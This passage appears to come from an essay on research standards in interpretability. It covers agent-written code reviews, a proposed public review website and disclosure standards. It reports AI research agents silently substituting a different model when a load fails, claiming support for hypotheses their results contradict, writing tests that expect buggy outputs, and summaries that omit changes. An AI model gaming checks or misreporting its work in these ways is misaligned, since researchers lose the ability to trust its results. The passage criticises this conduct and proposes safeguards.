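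Agents can also substitute something else when a step fails. In one project that MechEvalAgent reviewed, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model did not load. Research code should usually stop with an error instead, because otherwise the researcher may attribute the results to a model that never ran.

Some agents draw a positive conclusion whatever the results. One agent trying to replicate the GPT-2 circuit for names wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. However, its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so it preferred the wrong one. The agent had probably seen the published circuit in its training data and may have repeated the known conclusion. Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts of the model.

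Tests are a weaker safeguard when the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests. *The Story is Not the Science* mentions AI-written validation code that checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task. An agent may also run its code and write a test that expects whatever result it saw. Suppose a patching script divides by 3.0 instead of 4.0 and prints 0.67 when the answer should be 0.5. A test that expects 0.67 will pass, and will fail if someone later fixes the bug.

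To keep the tests independent of the code, the researcher can work out the expected values from the formula before the agent writes any code, or give the formula, but not the code, to a different person or model and ask them to write the tests. Inserting a few bugs on purpose will then show whether the tests can fail. The researcher should also choose the dataset, the number of examples and the method in advance, and compare these choices with what the code used. The agent's own summary is not enough for this comparison, because it may leave out changes that matter.

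AI can still be a useful second reader of human code. In the blog series *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Giles describes asking ChatGPT to check a draft about some home-made language models. ChatGPT found a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing it changed the ranking of Giles's own models, but OpenAI's models still did better than all of them. Like the agent that found the swapped matrices at Amazon, ChatGPT pointed to a specific fault that a person could confirm. A false alarm would have wasted a few minutes, but the bug could have stayed in place if ChatGPT had wrongly said the code was correct.

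### Continuous public review

Reviewers usually examine a paper once, before publication, but many errors are found later. Lan and colleagues propose a public website where researchers could comment on interpretability claims at any time and post replications, failed experiments and partial results that are too small for a paper.

Much replication already happens, but the results are hard to find. Josh Engels exposed the error in Heimersheim's k-means comparison by trying to reproduce the comparison. Lan and colleagues describe another case, in which a researcher retested the GPT-2 circuit for names with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That result appeared in a comment on a blog post, so someone who read only the paper would not see it.

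The website would also record which claims depend on which others. If someone refuted a claim, the website would warn anyone following a claim that relied on it. Such a warning could have reached readers of the papers about ROME's sudden collapses as soon as someone reported the bug. Over time, researchers would turn the lessons from these discussions into guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence.

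Reviewing takes a lot of work and brings little prestige. If each review takes 3.35 hours, one person working full time could check about 12 published projects a week, but the MechEvalAgent study shows that a review of that length misses many problems. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles on their proposed site, listing people's reviews and replications, will help those people's careers. The site would also need people to remove spam and decide who counts as an expert, which could give a small group too much influence. It would be of little use without users, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited any.

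Lan and colleagues want to start a discussion about standards, not impose finished rules. They argue against waiting, though some researchers may think the field is too young for standards, because research will become harder to organize as it grows. They also argue that general methods such as activation patching will last even if particular techniques don't.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because good advice about details can go out of date quickly. For example, a guideline that recommended ghost grads when Anthropic introduced them would have been wrong within about two months.

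Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a medical model in which the auditors reproduce the main results but reject the study because it measured probability instead of the logit difference. The auditors are right in this example, since several components that seemed important have little or no effect on the logit difference. However, the logit difference can miss a patch that makes the model give neither of the two answers it compares. A rule that always required this metric would make studies easier to compare, but they could all miss the same effects.

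Standards for what researchers disclose carry less risk than standards for which methods they use. Lan and colleagues cite as a precedent MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. An equivalent for interpretability could require researchers to report the code, the exact model version, the number of examples scored and what replaced any ablated parts. Researchers could follow it without agreeing on the best metric, and it would have revealed that the score of 0.66 came from 20 examples.
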